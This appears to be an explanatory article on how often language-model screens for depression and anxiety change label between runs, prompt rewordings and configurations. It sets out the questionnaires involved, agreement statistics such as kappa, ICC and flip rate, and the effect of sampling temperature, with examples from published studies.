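# Run-to-Run and Paraphrase Sensitivity of Language-Model Screening from Clinical Interview Transcripts

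## From interview transcript to screening label

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Researchers give the model an interview transcript and a prompt, which is a written request to judge how depressed or anxious the speaker is. Software then turns the model's answer into a screening label, which is either positive, meaning that someone should assess the speaker further, or negative. The same interview can get a different label when someone runs the model again, rewords the prompt, changes the answer options or prepares the transcript differently.

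One participant in a set of research interviews scored 5 out of 24 on the PHQ-8, an eight-question depression questionnaire. A positive screen requires a score of 10 or more, so this was a negative screen with mild symptoms. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) ran the interview through 880 configurations, and half produced a positive screen. Each configuration combined a model, the software that runs it, a prompt wording, an answer format, a version of the transcript, a scoring rule and a cut-off. Lin deliberately included a broad range of configurations, even weak ones, so some disagreement was inevitable, but an even split is a lot of disagreement about someone who scored 5.

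### What a positive screen means

Screening for depression is different from diagnosing it. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) describes screening as a two-step procedure. A clinic gives a questionnaire with a preset cut-off to people who have not already been identified as depressed, then assesses those who screen positive to see whether they meet the criteria for major depression. The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends depression screening, but its Canadian counterpart and the UK National Screening Committee do not.

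The second step matters because the cut-off includes many people who do not have major depression. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020), in *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence*, pooled 44 studies whose 9,242 participants had completed both the PHQ-9 and a diagnostic interview that calls for clinical judgement. On the questionnaire, 24.6% scored 10 or more, while 12.1% had major depression according to the interview.

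On the PHQ-9, people rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm. Earlier studies cited in *The WONE Index as a Multidimensional Assessment of Stress Resilience* found the two versions almost equally accurate. PHQ-8 totals run from 0 to 24. Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues (2019), in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge*, give the usual severity bands: mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15, and severe from 20.

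The other common questionnaire in this work is the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS), which has separate anxiety and depression scales of 0 to 21. *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 2026) uses its established bands: 0 to 7 is normal, 8 to 10 borderline, and 11 or more clinical. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no label from the HADS therefore has to decide whether borderline scores count as a yes.

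Even the PHQ cut-off of 10 is partly a convention. Across the 100 studies in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, the best-performing cut-off ranged from 3 to 18, with a median of 10. The median study had only 28 people with major depression, so chance probably accounts for much of that spread.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Sensitivity is the share of people with a positive reference result whom a screen labels positive. Specificity is the share of people with a negative reference result whom it labels negative. Negeri and colleagues estimated both at 0.85 for a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, using interviews designed for trained clinicians as the reference.

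If 100 of 1,000 people have major depression, about the share in Negeri and colleagues' data, a questionnaire with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity flags 85 of them, but also 135 of the other 900. Even at this accuracy, fewer than four in ten of the 220 people who screen positive have the condition.

Both numbers depend on the cut-off, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every positive case scores higher than every negative one. Adding five points to everyone's score would leave the AUC unchanged but move many people across the cut-off of 10.

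Two models with the same AUC can produce very different screening labels. In Lin's study, gpt-oss 20B and Qwen2.5 7B each had a median AUC of 0.81 across 80 configurations. But gpt-oss 20B had a median sensitivity of 31% and specificity of 95%, so it missed most of the people with positive questionnaires. Qwen2.5 7B had a median sensitivity of 93% and specificity of 45%, so it flagged more than half of the people with negative ones.

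Published accuracy figures for language models are often good. Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, reviewed 18 studies and found that generative models screened for depression and anxiety with a sensitivity between 0.84 and 0.93 and a specificity between 0.80 and 0.96. But Lin observes that earlier evaluations usually examined few configurations, so a good figure for one configuration doesn't show how similar ones would have classified the same people.

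The reference result in transcript research is usually the speaker's own questionnaire rather than a clinician's diagnosis. When a model flags someone who scored 5, its label conflicts with that person's report, but the report may itself be wrong because people can lack insight into their symptoms or prefer not to disclose them. No clinician rated the transcripts in Lin's study, so its results cannot show whether the model's label or a given participant's report was correct, or whether clinicians reading the same transcripts would have disagreed less. Counting flips requires no reference, only a check of whether two labels for the same person match.

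### The interviews

Much of the research uses DAIC-WOZ, a collection of 189 interviews. A human operator in another room controls the interviewer, an animated on-screen figure named Ellie (hence "WOZ", for "Wizard of Oz"). Ellie has 191 prompts, according to the paper *DAIC-WOZ* (2024). Some are general questions, such as "what are you like when you don't get enough sleep?", and others only keep the conversation going or express sympathy.

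The extended version, E-DAIC, brings the total to 275 participants. In the added interviews, Ellie runs without an operator. Speech recognition software transcribed these interviews, whereas people transcribed those in DAIC-WOZ. *SIGMA* (2026), which uses the recordings to estimate depression severity, reports that the participants were adults in the United States, including veterans and members of the general population, who answered online advertisements and flyers. They were not selected by diagnosis. They completed the PHQ-8 before talking to Ellie, and 57 of the original 189 (30.2%) scored 10 or more.

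A conversation with Ellie may never touch on some PHQ-8 symptoms, such as changes in appetite or trouble concentrating. A model that has to rate those symptoms must then do so without any direct evidence from the transcript.

Loweimi and colleagues used even shorter transcripts, averaging 152 words. During the Covid-19 lockdown, 111 participants in Scotland recorded themselves at home for a minute or two describing their daily lives, and filled in the HADS on the same day. The recordings are monologues rather than interviews, but the steps from speech to score are the same.

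### One transcript through the pipeline

The first step is to transcribe the recording, and a typist and a speech recogniser produce different texts. On the Scottish recordings, the Whisper recogniser got between 8.6% and 10.1% of words wrong, depending on the version, and tended to drop hesitations such as "erm". Loweimi and colleagues prompt the model to look for these hesitations as possible signs of distress. Someone must also decide whether to give the model the whole conversation or only the participant's side.

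Lin's prompt contains a one-sentence description of the transcript, the transcript itself, an instruction, the permitted answers and a single PHQ-8 question, in that order. One version of the instruction asks the model to complete the questionnaire on the participant's behalf. Another opens by telling the model to act as an experienced psychiatrist. A third tells it to rate any symptom that nobody discussed as "not at all", which changes the rules of assessment as well as the wording. The answers can be the digits 0 to 3 or the letters A to D, and the letters can run in either direction.

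The model's rating comes from text generated one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw. Because the draws are random, a second run (the same configuration executed again on the same transcript) can give a different answer. The numerical precision of the model file and the program that runs it can also shift the probabilities slightly.

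Lin did not draw at all. The model's reply already began with "Answer:", and Lin read off the probabilities of the four permitted answers at that point and rescaled them to add up to 1. If p₀, p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of ratings 0 to 3, one scoring rule takes the expected value,

0·p₀ + 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃,

and another takes the single most likely rating. Suppose the probabilities are 0.10, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.20. The expected value is 1.55, while the most likely rating is 1. If all eight questions came out this way, the first rule would give a total of 12.4 and the second a total of 8. With the cut-off at 10, the person screens positive under one rule and negative under the other, although the model has computed exactly the same thing.

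The last step applies a cut-off to the total score, and the resulting label doesn't show how far the total was from the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10, totals of 9.9 and 10.1 get different labels, while 10.1 and 24 get the same one. A flip, which is a change of label for the same person between two runs or configurations, can therefore come from a tiny shift in a score near the cut-off or from a large shift in any score.

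### Three ways of asking

The shortest request asks the model only whether a person screens positive, yes or no. Bartal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 this way to look for post-traumatic stress in what 1,295 women had written about their recent childbirth. Morales Gil and colleagues list the model's sensitivity as 0.20 and its specificity as 0.99 when it was given no examples. The AUC was 0.60, which is the average of the two, as it always is when there are only two possible outputs. A clinic that receives only a yes or no also can't adjust the cut-off, unless its software reads the probability the model assigned to "yes".

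Asking the model for a total score keeps more information than asking for a label. Loweimi and colleagues ask the model to act as a clinical psychologist and linguist, work through psychological and linguistic signs in turn, give HADS scores for anxiety and depression, and list the words in the transcript that influenced each score. The clinic then applies a cut-off, but the questionnaire's usual cut-off may not suit the model's scores. Ohse and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 estimate scores on a social anxiety questionnaire from interviews with 51 people. The estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.79, but the best cut-off for the estimates was 18, compared with 25 for the questionnaire.

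The remaining approach is to ask about each symptom separately and add up the ratings. This shows how each symptom contributed to the total, though the individual ratings can be unreliable. Teferra, Perivolaris and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging large language models for automated depression screening*, tested seven models on the eight PHQ-8 questions for 100 DAIC-WOZ interviews. The best, GPT-4o, matched the participant's own 0-to-3 rating 48.9% of the time on average, and 75.9% when the team reduced each rating to two classes.

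Adding symptom scores also adds up their biases. If a model scores each of eight symptoms half a point too high, the total is four points too high. Lin found that when models answered with digits, the sums were higher than directly requested totals in 8 of 11 models, although the two methods ranked participants about equally well, with a median AUC of 0.78 for each.

### What a flip does to a patient

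In ordinary screening, only people who screen positive go on to a fuller assessment, so if someone with depression flips to negative, no later step will catch the mistake. A flip to positive does less harm, but a person who did not need an assessment has the worry of being sent for one and perhaps takes the appointment of someone who did. Lin points out that where a service has a fixed number of places, two configurations can produce referral lists of the same length with different names on them.

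Changes in a patient's score are also hard to interpret if the software changes between screenings. Suppose a patient's score falls from 12 to 8 over three months of treatment, during which the clinic updates its transcription software or its model. The clinic cannot tell from the two scores alone whether the patient is recovering or the update lowered the score.

Most of the direct evidence on flips comes from small models with downloadable weights, largely because of the terms on the data. The conditions on USC ICT's *DAIC-WOZ Database* page restrict the recordings to academics and other non-profit researchers because of what the participants consented to. Lin interpreted the licences as requiring local processing, sent no transcript text to outside services and used models of up to 21 billion parameters (learned numbers). Loweimi and colleagues, working with different data, also chose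 open models, with 8 to 14.7 billion parameters.

Studies differ in their models and methods. Teferra and colleagues included GPT-4o and Gemini, but they set out to compare accuracy, not to count how often one person's label changes. *GPT-4 on Clinic Depression Assessment* (2025) also used DAIC-WOZ transcripts. Lin's models were small and had to answer without first writing out any reasoning, and Lin warns that frontier models used as intended may behave differently.

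## How stability is measured

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance on medical software that uses AI distinguishes repeatability, which is how closely measurements agree under the same conditions, from reproducibility, which is how closely they agree when the conditions change in a way chosen beforehand. In screening, running one configuration twice tests repeatability, and comparing two configurations, such as ones with differently worded prompts, tests reproducibility.

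Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, turned both definitions into scores for language models. They gave three models 518 questions based on the US medical licensing exam and 90 real cases from a network for undiagnosed diseases, using five prompts that asked for different styles of reasoning. They ran each combination of model, prompt, and question or case 100 times, producing 912,000 answers.

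Two of the four scores compare what the answers mean. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

semantic repeatability = (1 + average cosine over all pairs of runs) / 2

Semantic reproducibility uses the same formula, but it first averages the 100 embeddings for each prompt and then compares the averages.

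The other two scores use entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If k is the number of tokens the model can choose from at each step (30 in this study), then

internal repeatability = 1 − average entropy / log₂ k

Internal reproducibility replaces the average entropy with the average difference in entropy between prompts.

These scores were built for free-text diagnoses and can miss a flipped label, so screening studies need to compare the labels themselves. "This person screens positive" and "this person screens negative" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close. Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is more likely. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 90% under one prompt and 10% under another, the entropy is the same both times and internal reproducibility is perfect, but the label will usually flip.

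### Counting flips

The flip rate is the share of people whose label changes between two runs or two configurations. If b people go from positive to negative and c go from negative to positive, out of n people,

flip rate = (b + c) / n

It helps to report b and c separately, because ten flips leave the number of referrals unchanged if five go each way but take ten people off the referral list if all go from positive to negative.

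With more than two runs, pairwise disagreement does the same job. If k of a person's m labels are positive, the chance that two of those labels, picked at random, differ is

2k(m − k) / [m(m − 1)]

Four positive labels and one negative give a pairwise disagreement of 0.4, because 4 of the 10 pairs differ. The participant who scored 5 on the PHQ-8 and screened positive in half of Lin's 880 configurations has a pairwise disagreement of 0.50, the highest possible with that many labels. A study's overall pairwise disagreement is the average across participants.

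Some studies instead report how often all runs agree, which depends heavily on the number of runs even when the model is equally unstable. If a person has a 10% chance of screening positive on each run, the results will not all match 18% of the time with two runs, 41% with five, and 88% with 20.

Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, report both kinds of figure. They had ChatGPT-5.5 write checklists of cost issues for clinicians to raise before knee replacements, and repeated the task three times for 24 patients. Of 180 items that experts considered necessary, 70% appeared in all three runs. Any two runs overlapped more than that, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.81 to 0.82. Jaccard similarity is the number of items that two lists share divided by the number that appear on either. It would suit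 the lists of influential words that Loweimi and colleagues ask their models for, and it also works for referral lists. If a people screen positive both times,

Jaccard similarity of positive labels = a / (a + b + c)

### Agreement beyond chance

A low flip rate can be unimpressive when nearly everyone gets the same label. A program that ignored the transcripts and labelled a random 5% of people positive would agree with itself on about 90% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

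κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matching labels, and Pₑ is the share that would match by chance if the labels in each run were assigned at random, keeping that run's proportion of positives. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose a model labels 100 transcripts twice. It labels 10 positive both times and 80 negative both times, and five change in each direction. The observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.90. Each run has 15 positives, so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.745. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

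Now suppose 45 people are positive both times and 45 negative both times, again with five flips each way. Pₑ drops to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80, although the same number of people flipped. When both runs have the same share of positives, p, the formula simplifies to

κ = 1 − flip rate / [2p(1 − p)]

so for a fixed flip rate, kappa falls as positives become rarer (or negatives do).

Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, and some prefer a measure that avoids it, such as Gwet's AC1. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues, 2026) uses AC1 for this reason when comparing models with human raters. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but with two labels it sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of positives. The table applies both measures to four versions of the example, each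 with ten flips.

| Positive both times | Negative both times | Flips to negative / to positive | Kappa | AC1 | Jaccard similarity of positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 5 / 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 80 | 5 / 5 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 80 | 10 / 0 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 90 | 5 / 5 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

In the bottom row, nobody screens positive twice, so a positive label is no guide to the next run's result. Kappa is slightly below zero there, but AC1 is at its highest. For screening, the fall in kappa reflects a real drop in how often positive results repeat. With 45 stable positives, someone flagged in one run has a 90% chance of being flagged in the other, compared with 67% when there are ten. Still, kappas from a general clinic and a depression ward aren't comparable unless the share of positives is known for both. Kappa also barely reflects the direction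 in which labels change between runs. It is almost the same in the two middle rows, even though referrals fall from 20 to 10 in one of them.

Human interviewers produce the same pattern. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a study in which trained interviewers asked 60 people the same standardised questions twice, about nine days apart. The two interviews agreed on whether the person had ever had major depression in 90.0% of cases, with a kappa of 0.77. Agreement was higher for persistent depressive disorder, at 93.3%, but kappa was lower, at 0.68, because only seven people received that diagnosis in each interview.

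The 95% confidence interval around that 0.68 ran from 0.38 to 0.97. Even with 100 transcripts, the kappa of 0.61 in the worked example has an interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Running the model more times on the same transcripts gives a better estimate for those people, but it can't show how the model would classify others.

### More runs, missing answers

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels. Fleiss' kappa handles any fixed number of runs with the same basic formula. Pₒ becomes 1 minus the average pairwise disagreement, and Pₑ comes from the share of positives across all runs together:

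Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)²

Fleiss' kappa pools the runs and so treats them as interchangeable, which fits repeated runs of one configuration. Cohen's kappa keeps a separate share of positives for each configuration, so it makes more sense for comparing two particular configurations.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels among the people. In the example with ten stable positives, alpha is 0.61, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it allows people to have different numbers of labels and, with numerical scores, can count a large difference as worse than a small one.

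Language models sometimes leave gaps in the data by giving invalid answers. In Stadler and colleagues' study, the small model Mistral 7B sometimes gave scores that were not on the scale, such as 3 on a scale of 0 to 2. This happened only eight times, and the team excluded the affected entries. Where invalid answers are more common, a study should also report them, because a configuration that labels a person in one run but gives no valid label in the next is unstable too.

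### Agreement between scores

When a model produces a total score, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It divides the variation in scores into differences between people, offsets between configurations, and leftover error. An offset is a configuration's average over-rating or under-rating. With V for variance, the two common forms are

consistency ICC = V(people) / [V(people) + V(error)]

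absolute-agreement ICC = V(people) / [V(people) + V(offsets) + V(error)]

Suppose people's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, so V(people) is 25, and one configuration rates everyone exactly four points higher than another. The consistency ICC is 1, but the offsets have a variance of 8, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 25/33, or 0.76. Readers may therefore miss a four-point shift if a paper reports "the ICC" without giving its form. Generalizability coefficients extend this division of variance to several sources at once, such as model, wording and answer format.

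The ICC also depends on how much the people in the sample differ from one another. If random error has a standard deviation of 2 points, the ICC is 0.86 when people's scores have a standard deviation of 5. If their symptoms are similar and that standard deviation is 2, the ICC falls to 0.50. Adding very healthy and very ill people to a study can raise the ICC without making anyone's label more stable.

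Labels can flip between runs even when the absolute-agreement ICC is excellent. Suppose five people score 2, 9, 9, 16 and 22 in one run, and 2, 10, 10, 16 and 22 in the next. The ICC is above 0.99 because the one-point changes are small compared with the 20-point range of scores. But with a cut-off of 10, two of the five people flip from negative to positive, and Cohen's kappa is only 0.29. Conversely, a change from 12 to 22 lowers the ICC but leaves the label positive.

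Stadler and colleagues' study appears to show such a gap in real data. Four models used a rubric to score 122 summaries that medical students wrote about virtual patients. The rubric had two items scored 0 or 1 and four scored 0 to 2. Each model ran five times under each of four prompts, at temperature zero. With the plainest prompt, Mistral Large had an ICC of 0.92 but a Fleiss' kappa of 0.66.

Most of that gap comes from how the team calculated the ICC. Their figure is for the average of five runs, which is steadier than any single run, whereas Fleiss' kappa compares individual runs. The Spearman–Brown formula converts one to the other:

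single-run ICC = 0.92 / (5 − 4 × 0.92) ≈ 0.70

That is close to the kappa of 0.66. The gap is larger for the smaller Mistral 7B. With the same prompt, its ICC of 0.88 converts to about 0.59 for a single run, still far above its kappa of 0.32. This is probably partly because the ICC treats a change from 1 to 2 as smaller than a change from 0 to 2, while Fleiss' kappa counts both as mismatches. The rubric has no screening cut-off, so none of these figures is a flip rate.

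Both statistics compare a model only with itself, so a model that scored every summary one point too high in all five runs would get perfect results on both. Stadler and colleagues' explanation for the gaps, a systematic offset between the models' scoring scale and the human one, therefore seems unlikely.

### Agreement across rewordings

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two metrics specifically for prompt wording. They call one of them "sensitivity", but it has nothing to do with the share of positive cases that a screen catches, so "prompt sensitivity" is a safer name. To calculate it, researchers write a number of paraphrases of a prompt, run each on the same text, and average the results to get p(y), the probability of each label y. With C possible labels,

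prompt sensitivity = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) / ln C

Prompt sensitivity is the entropy of the labels across paraphrases, scaled to run from 0, when every paraphrase gives the same label, to 1, when the labels split evenly. It requires no reference result. Its values can look alarmingly high beside a flip rate. If three of 30 paraphrases give a person a positive label, prompt sensitivity is 0.47, while pairwise disagreement is only 0.19.

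The formula can mix the effect of wording with randomness in the model's answers. A model that gave "positive" a probability of 50% under every paraphrase would have a prompt sensitivity of 1, even though the wording made no difference. Errica and colleagues largely avoided this by setting the temperature to zero and fixing the random seed, so repeated runs of the same paraphrase gave nearly the same answer.

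Their other metric, consistency, compares different texts that belong in the same class. For two labels, with p₁ and p₂ as two people's probabilities of screening positive across the paraphrases,

consistency = 1 − |p₁ − p₂|

If two people both have positive questionnaires, but the model screens one positive under 90% of paraphrases and the other under 20%, their consistency is 0.3. Calculating consistency requires a reference result, unlike calculating prompt sensitivity. Consistency also suits depression scores poorly, because PHQ-8 totals of 10 and 24 belong to the same class, yet a model's results can reasonably vary more for a total of 10.

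The two metrics can diverge sharply. When Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 70B sort Web of Science texts into seven classes using 30 paraphrases of the prompt, average prompt sensitivity was 0.04, but consistency was 0.48. The model mostly gave the same answer for a given text across paraphrases, but it gave different answers to texts of the same class. Rewording the prompt would do little to fix that.

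### What counts as good agreement

Papers often give these statistics verbal labels. *Validity and reliability of the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview in Sub-Saharan Africa* labels a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". It adds that the common threshold of 0.60 for good reliability is arbitrary, and that diagnostic testing may require a kappa above 0.80.

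Other scales are stricter or more lenient. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, use Krippendorff's convention, under which values below 0.67 are poor and only values of 0.80 or higher are acceptable. They also show that psychiatry's standards have loosened. In the 1970s, Spitzer and Fleiss considered a kappa satisfactory only above 0.7. Four decades later, in the field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, 0.40 to 0.59 counted as "good" and 0.60 to 0.79 as "very good".

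The kappa of 0.61 from the worked example would therefore count as unsatisfactory by the standards of the 1970s, very good by those of the DSM-5 trials, and poor by Krippendorff's convention. Readers learn more from being told that the result changed between runs for ten people in 100, and that a third of those flagged in one run were not flagged in the other.

### How well psychiatrists agree

The DSM-5 field trials are also a tempting benchmark for language models, because agreement between clinicians was so low. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports that, at 11 academic centres, two clinicians interviewed the same patient in their usual way and independently decided which diagnoses applied. The interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart, according to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*.

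Boberg and colleagues list the resulting kappas as 0.28 for major depression, 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.56 for bipolar I disorder. If each clinician diagnosed depression in 30% of patients, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they disagreed on 30 of every 100 patients.

A model could easily beat the field trials' 0.28 by rereading a transcript, but the comparison would be unfair because the clinicians had more reasons to disagree. The second clinician may have asked different questions or applied the criteria differently, and the patient may have felt different that day or described the same symptoms differently. When the same model reads the same transcript twice, its results can differ only because of random draws and small numerical differences in the computation.

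People also agree much better when they assess the same interview. For *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, a second rater watched recordings of a tenth of the diagnostic interviews, and agreement with the original interviewer on major depression had a kappa of 0.84. *Moving Toward DSM-5* (Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues, 2010) criticised earlier reliability studies for having raters assess the same interview, because that design leaves out differences between interviewers and day-to-day changes in patients' answers. The wording of the questions also matters. The DIA-X-5 study used separate interviews, but its interviewers followed a standard script, and its kappa for major depression was 0.77. Its volunteers differed from the field trials' patients, so the script may explain only part of the difference in kappa between the studies.

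Boberg and colleagues' own experiment is closer to a model reading a transcript. They asked 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries to each diagnose one or two of nine written cases, choosing from 30 disorders. Everyone who received a case was given the same information. Two doctors agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48. More experienced doctors did not agree significantly more than others.

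That overall figure comes from a much harder choice than yes or no, and four of the nine cases were schizophrenia or a related disorder, where disagreement was greatest. On the case written to depict depression, 88% of doctors chose a depressive disorder, so two doctors picked at random would disagree on whether it was a depressive disorder about 21% of the time. This figure can be compared with pairwise disagreement for language models, but it rests on a single case taken from a published casebook.

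Different doctors reading one case resemble different models or configurations reading one transcript. Repeated runs of a single configuration are more like one clinician rating the same transcript again after enough time to forget the first rating. To match the DSM-5 trials, researchers would have to interview each person twice and have the model rate both transcripts.

### Which metric answers which question

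| Question | Metric | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How many people get a different label the second time? | Flip rate | Flips in each direction |
| How likely are two random runs or configurations to disagree about someone? | Pairwise disagreement | Number of runs or configurations |
| Do the same people end up on the referral list? | Jaccard similarity of positive labels | Length of each list |
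| Do two configurations agree more than chance would produce? | Cohen's kappa | Share of positives in each |
| Do several runs of one configuration agree more than chance would produce? | Fleiss' kappa | Overall share of positives |
| Do labels agree when some are missing? | Krippendorff's alpha | Number of invalid or missing answers |
| Do two configurations find the same differences between people? | Consistency ICC | Size of any offset |
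| Do they give people the same scores? | Absolute-agreement ICC | Whether it describes one run or an average |
| How evenly do paraphrases split a person's labels? | Errica and colleagues' prompt sensitivity | Temperature and number of paraphrases |
| Do people with the same reference result get similar labels across paraphrases? | Errica and colleagues' consistency | The reference and its cut-off |
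| Do written explanations keep the same meaning? | Shyr and colleagues' semantic scores | The embedding model, and the flip rate |

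## Repeated runs of the same prompt

Given the same prompt and transcript twice, a model calculates almost exactly the same probabilities both times. The label can still change because the software usually draws each token at random. How often it changes depends on the temperature and on how much more probable one label is than the others.

### How temperature affects the draw

The model first gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. The software divides the logits by the temperature, T, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. When only two labels are possible and their logits differ by d, the favoured label has a probability of

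p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

and two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If d is 1, the favoured label has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1, so two runs disagree about 39% of the time. They disagree about 21% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 1% of the time at 0.2.

Lowering the temperature reduces disagreement much less for transcripts on which the model is almost evenly split. If d is 0.1, two runs still disagree 47% of the time at a temperature of 0.2. The formula does not apply at a temperature of zero, where the software picks the token with the highest logit. Every run should then give the same label, though small numerical differences can still change it.

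With questionnaire scores, the temperature can also change which label comes out most often. In the earlier PHQ-8 example, the model gave the ratings 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.10, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.20 on each of the eight questions. If those are the probabilities at a temperature of 1, and the software draws each rating separately and adds them up, a cut-off of 10 gives these results:

| Temperature | Average total | Runs that screen positive | Chance that two runs disagree |
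|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 | 87% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 11.4 | 81% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 8.7 | 17% | 29% |
| 0 | 8.0 | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature moves probability from the ratings of 2 and 3 to the most likely rating, 1. The average total drops below the cut-off, and at intermediate temperatures two runs disagree more often than they do at a temperature of 1. A clinic that set the temperature to zero to make this person's result repeatable would get the opposite of the usual result at a temperature of 1.

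### Reasoning before the answer

Many prompts include an instruction to reason before answering, and every token of that reasoning is another random draw. The model predicts each token from the text before it, so a small early difference can lead to a different label.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a speaker mentions sleeping badly. In 60% of runs, the model's reasoning attributes this to low mood, and the model then has a 95% chance of answering "positive". In the other 40%, the reasoning attributes it to a new baby, and the chance is 5%. Overall, 59% of runs are positive, and two runs disagree 48% of the time. But the final answer's probabilities in any single run would show 95% for one label, which would hide this variation. Reasoning can also make labels more consistent if different lines of reasoning usually lead to the same conclusion.

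Lin had the model answer without reasoning and read the answer probabilities directly. Those probabilities are enough to calculate how well two runs at a temperature of 1 would agree, without repeating the run. When the model reasons first, researchers have to repeat the run and compare the answers, because they can't list all the reasoning the model might write.

Models can also make arithmetic errors in the steps they generate. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had psychiatric nurses act out ten scripted interviews, then asked GPT-4o to score each transcript on the 21 items of the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale three times, in separate chats, in November 2024. GPT-4o added up the total wrongly six times in the first round, four times in the second and never in the third. The totals averaged across the three rounds had an ICC of 0.97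 with those intended in the scripts, but a clinic that ran the prompt only once could not count on that level of agreement.

### Accuracy and consistency at three temperatures

*Assessing dimensions of thought disorder with large language models* (Pugh, Chandler and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of temperature. The study used transcripts of 26 people with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder and 25 without, who had told the story of Cinderella and explained how to do laundry. Two experts had rated the answers from 1 to 7 for coherence, content and tangentiality (drifting off the subject). Three models rated every answer twice at each of three temperatures, using the experts' rubric. The table shows the average correlations across the three ratings, with the Cinderella task first and the laundry task second.

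| Model | Temperature | Correlation between two runs | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.48 / 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.48 / 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 0.5 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.47 / 0.66 |
| GPT-4 | 1 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.49 / 0.63 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 0.69 |
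| Llama 3 70B | 0.5 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.49 / 0.69 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.46 / 0.68 |

The same temperature affected the models very differently. At a temperature of 1, then the default for OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5's ratings barely agreed across runs, while Llama 3's hardly changed. Based on the formula, the likely reason is that Llama 3 had larger gaps between the logits of its possible ratings. Pugh and colleagues were concerned that many studies using GPT models had not reported the temperature.

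At a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's Cinderella ratings agreed slightly better with the experts' averaged ratings (0.37) than with the model's ratings from a second run (0.32). This can happen because both runs contain random error, while the experts' averaged ratings contain little.

The team then had each model rate the coherence of 50 Cinderella stories another 25 times. At a temperature of 1, the highest and lowest ratings of the same story differed by an average of 2.38 points for GPT-3.5, 1.21 for GPT-4 and 0.54 for Llama 3. On a seven-point scale, a difference of more than two points could easily move someone across a cut-off.

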